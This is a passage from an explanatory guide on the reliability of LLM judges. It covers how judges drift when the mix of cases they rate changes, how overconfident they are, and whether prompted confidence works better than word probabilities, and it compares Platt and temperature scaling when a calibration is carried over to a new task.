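A judge can also drift when the cases it rates change, even if its model and prompt stay the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this with judges that rated an online shop's chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalization. An optimizer periodically rewrote the judges' prompts to bring their ratings closer to human ratings. After 214 conversation turns, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high and low ratings.

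All 12 combinations of judge and optimizer lost some of their advantage over the original prompt immediately after the change. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4-nano, a rewritten rubric's error was 58% lower than the original prompt's before the change and 12% higher afterwards. Further rewriting brought it to 25% lower. By the end, all 12 combinations were again better than the original prompt, but ten had a smaller advantage than before.

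Fixed anchors can't detect this kind of drift, because an unchanged judge keeps giving them the same scores. The developer also has to check some recent work, including examples from any new version of A. In a small test, Kleinkop and colleagues rewrote the prompt whenever the error on the last 20 ratings passed a threshold. This worked better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule (average error 0.47 against 0.53). But they got a human rating immediately after every turn, which few developers would.

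### The judge's confidence in its own verdicts

A judge's own estimate that a repair has an 80% chance of working can also be wrong, and any error affects the estimate it reaches after adjusting for the source. In the earlier example, "I am confident" raised an 80% estimate to 86% when A wrote it and to 98% when B did. If repairs that the judge puts at 80% work only 60% of the time, the correct figures are 69% and 94%.

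In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) found widespread overconfidence among 14 judges. The judges compared 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, with an average calibration error of 39 points. Even the best models were poorly calibrated. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was right 77% of the time, with an error of 12 points.

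The usual advice had been to ignore a judge's stated confidence and use the probabilities it assigned to the words of its verdict. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that this advice is out of date for leading models. Hsiao's prompt tells the judge that it has been overconfident in the past, then has it argue for "true", argue for "false", decide, and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

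On tests of factual accuracy, all ten judges had lower calibration error with this prompt than with a simpler request for confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error fell from 9.1 points to 3.3, and GPT-5.4's from 12.7 to 9.1. The warning about overconfidence produced most of the improvement. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 1.8 points for the five older models and raised it by 0.7 for the five newer ones, so a prompt that suits one version of a judge may not suit another.

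The evidence that stated confidence works better than word probabilities is narrower. Hsiao could compare them only on four GPT models, because Claude has never provided word probabilities and Google withdrew them from Gemini. On ratings of summaries, agreement between stated confidence and human scores improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while the results for word probabilities went up and down. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence also held up better on the more subjective criteria. Developers may have to use stated confidence with models that don't provide word probabilities.

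Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted to a judge's confidence on one kind of task also works on another. They used eight kinds of task, including maths, summaries and code. In their main experiment, with eight small judges and 448 transfers between kinds of task, they counted how often a correction made the judge's confidence less accurate, as measured by the Brier score.

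| Method | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 checked answers from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% of transfers worse | 12% worse |
| Temperature scaling | 13% worse | 9% worse |

Platt scaling was much riskier to carry over to a new task than temperature scaling, probably because it also shifts the whole scale by an amount that reflects how often the judge was right on the old task. Checking 16 answers from the new task made Platt scaling far safer but improved temperature scaling only slightly. Each task had only 40 items, so the percentages are rough.

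Carrying over a correction was riskier still for better judges. For four somewhat larger models, Platt scaling from another task made confidence less accurate in 55% of transfers. It also made confidence less accurate on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading model tested, whereas using 16 checked answers from the new task did not do so in any transfer. Afrin and Shihab also found that the difference in accuracy between two tasks only weakly predicted whether a correction would carry over, so it is safer to check a few answers from the new task than to rely on how similar its accuracy looks.

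### Why the judge comes first

Developers should therefore stabilize the judge's scale before correcting for sources. They can keep the same model version and prompt for as long as possible, though the provider may withdraw the model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study. When the judge has to change, developers can use the anchors to decide whether to reject the new version, rescore old work or convert the scores. They can then remeasure each source's correction with the judge they will use.

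This second step need not require new tests or expert checks. If the developer has kept A's checked repairs, the new judge can score them and the developer can compare its verdicts with the old test results. The record of A's words also remains valid, as long as the results came from tests or people. In the earlier example, A's confident answers were right 69% of the time, whichever judge scored them. Measurements that include the old judge's scores no longer apply, such as how often it passed A's working and faulty repairs, or how much A's phrase added to the judge's own finding.

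Correcting for each source before re-anchoring the judge can make a change in the judge look like a difference between sources. Suppose the old judge scored A's checked cases, and a new judge that scores all repairs one point lower scored B's. B will appear to need a more generous correction, so the developer adds a point to its scores. If the developer later uses the anchors to detect the shift and adds a point to every source's scores, B's will end up a point too high because the same error was corrected twice.
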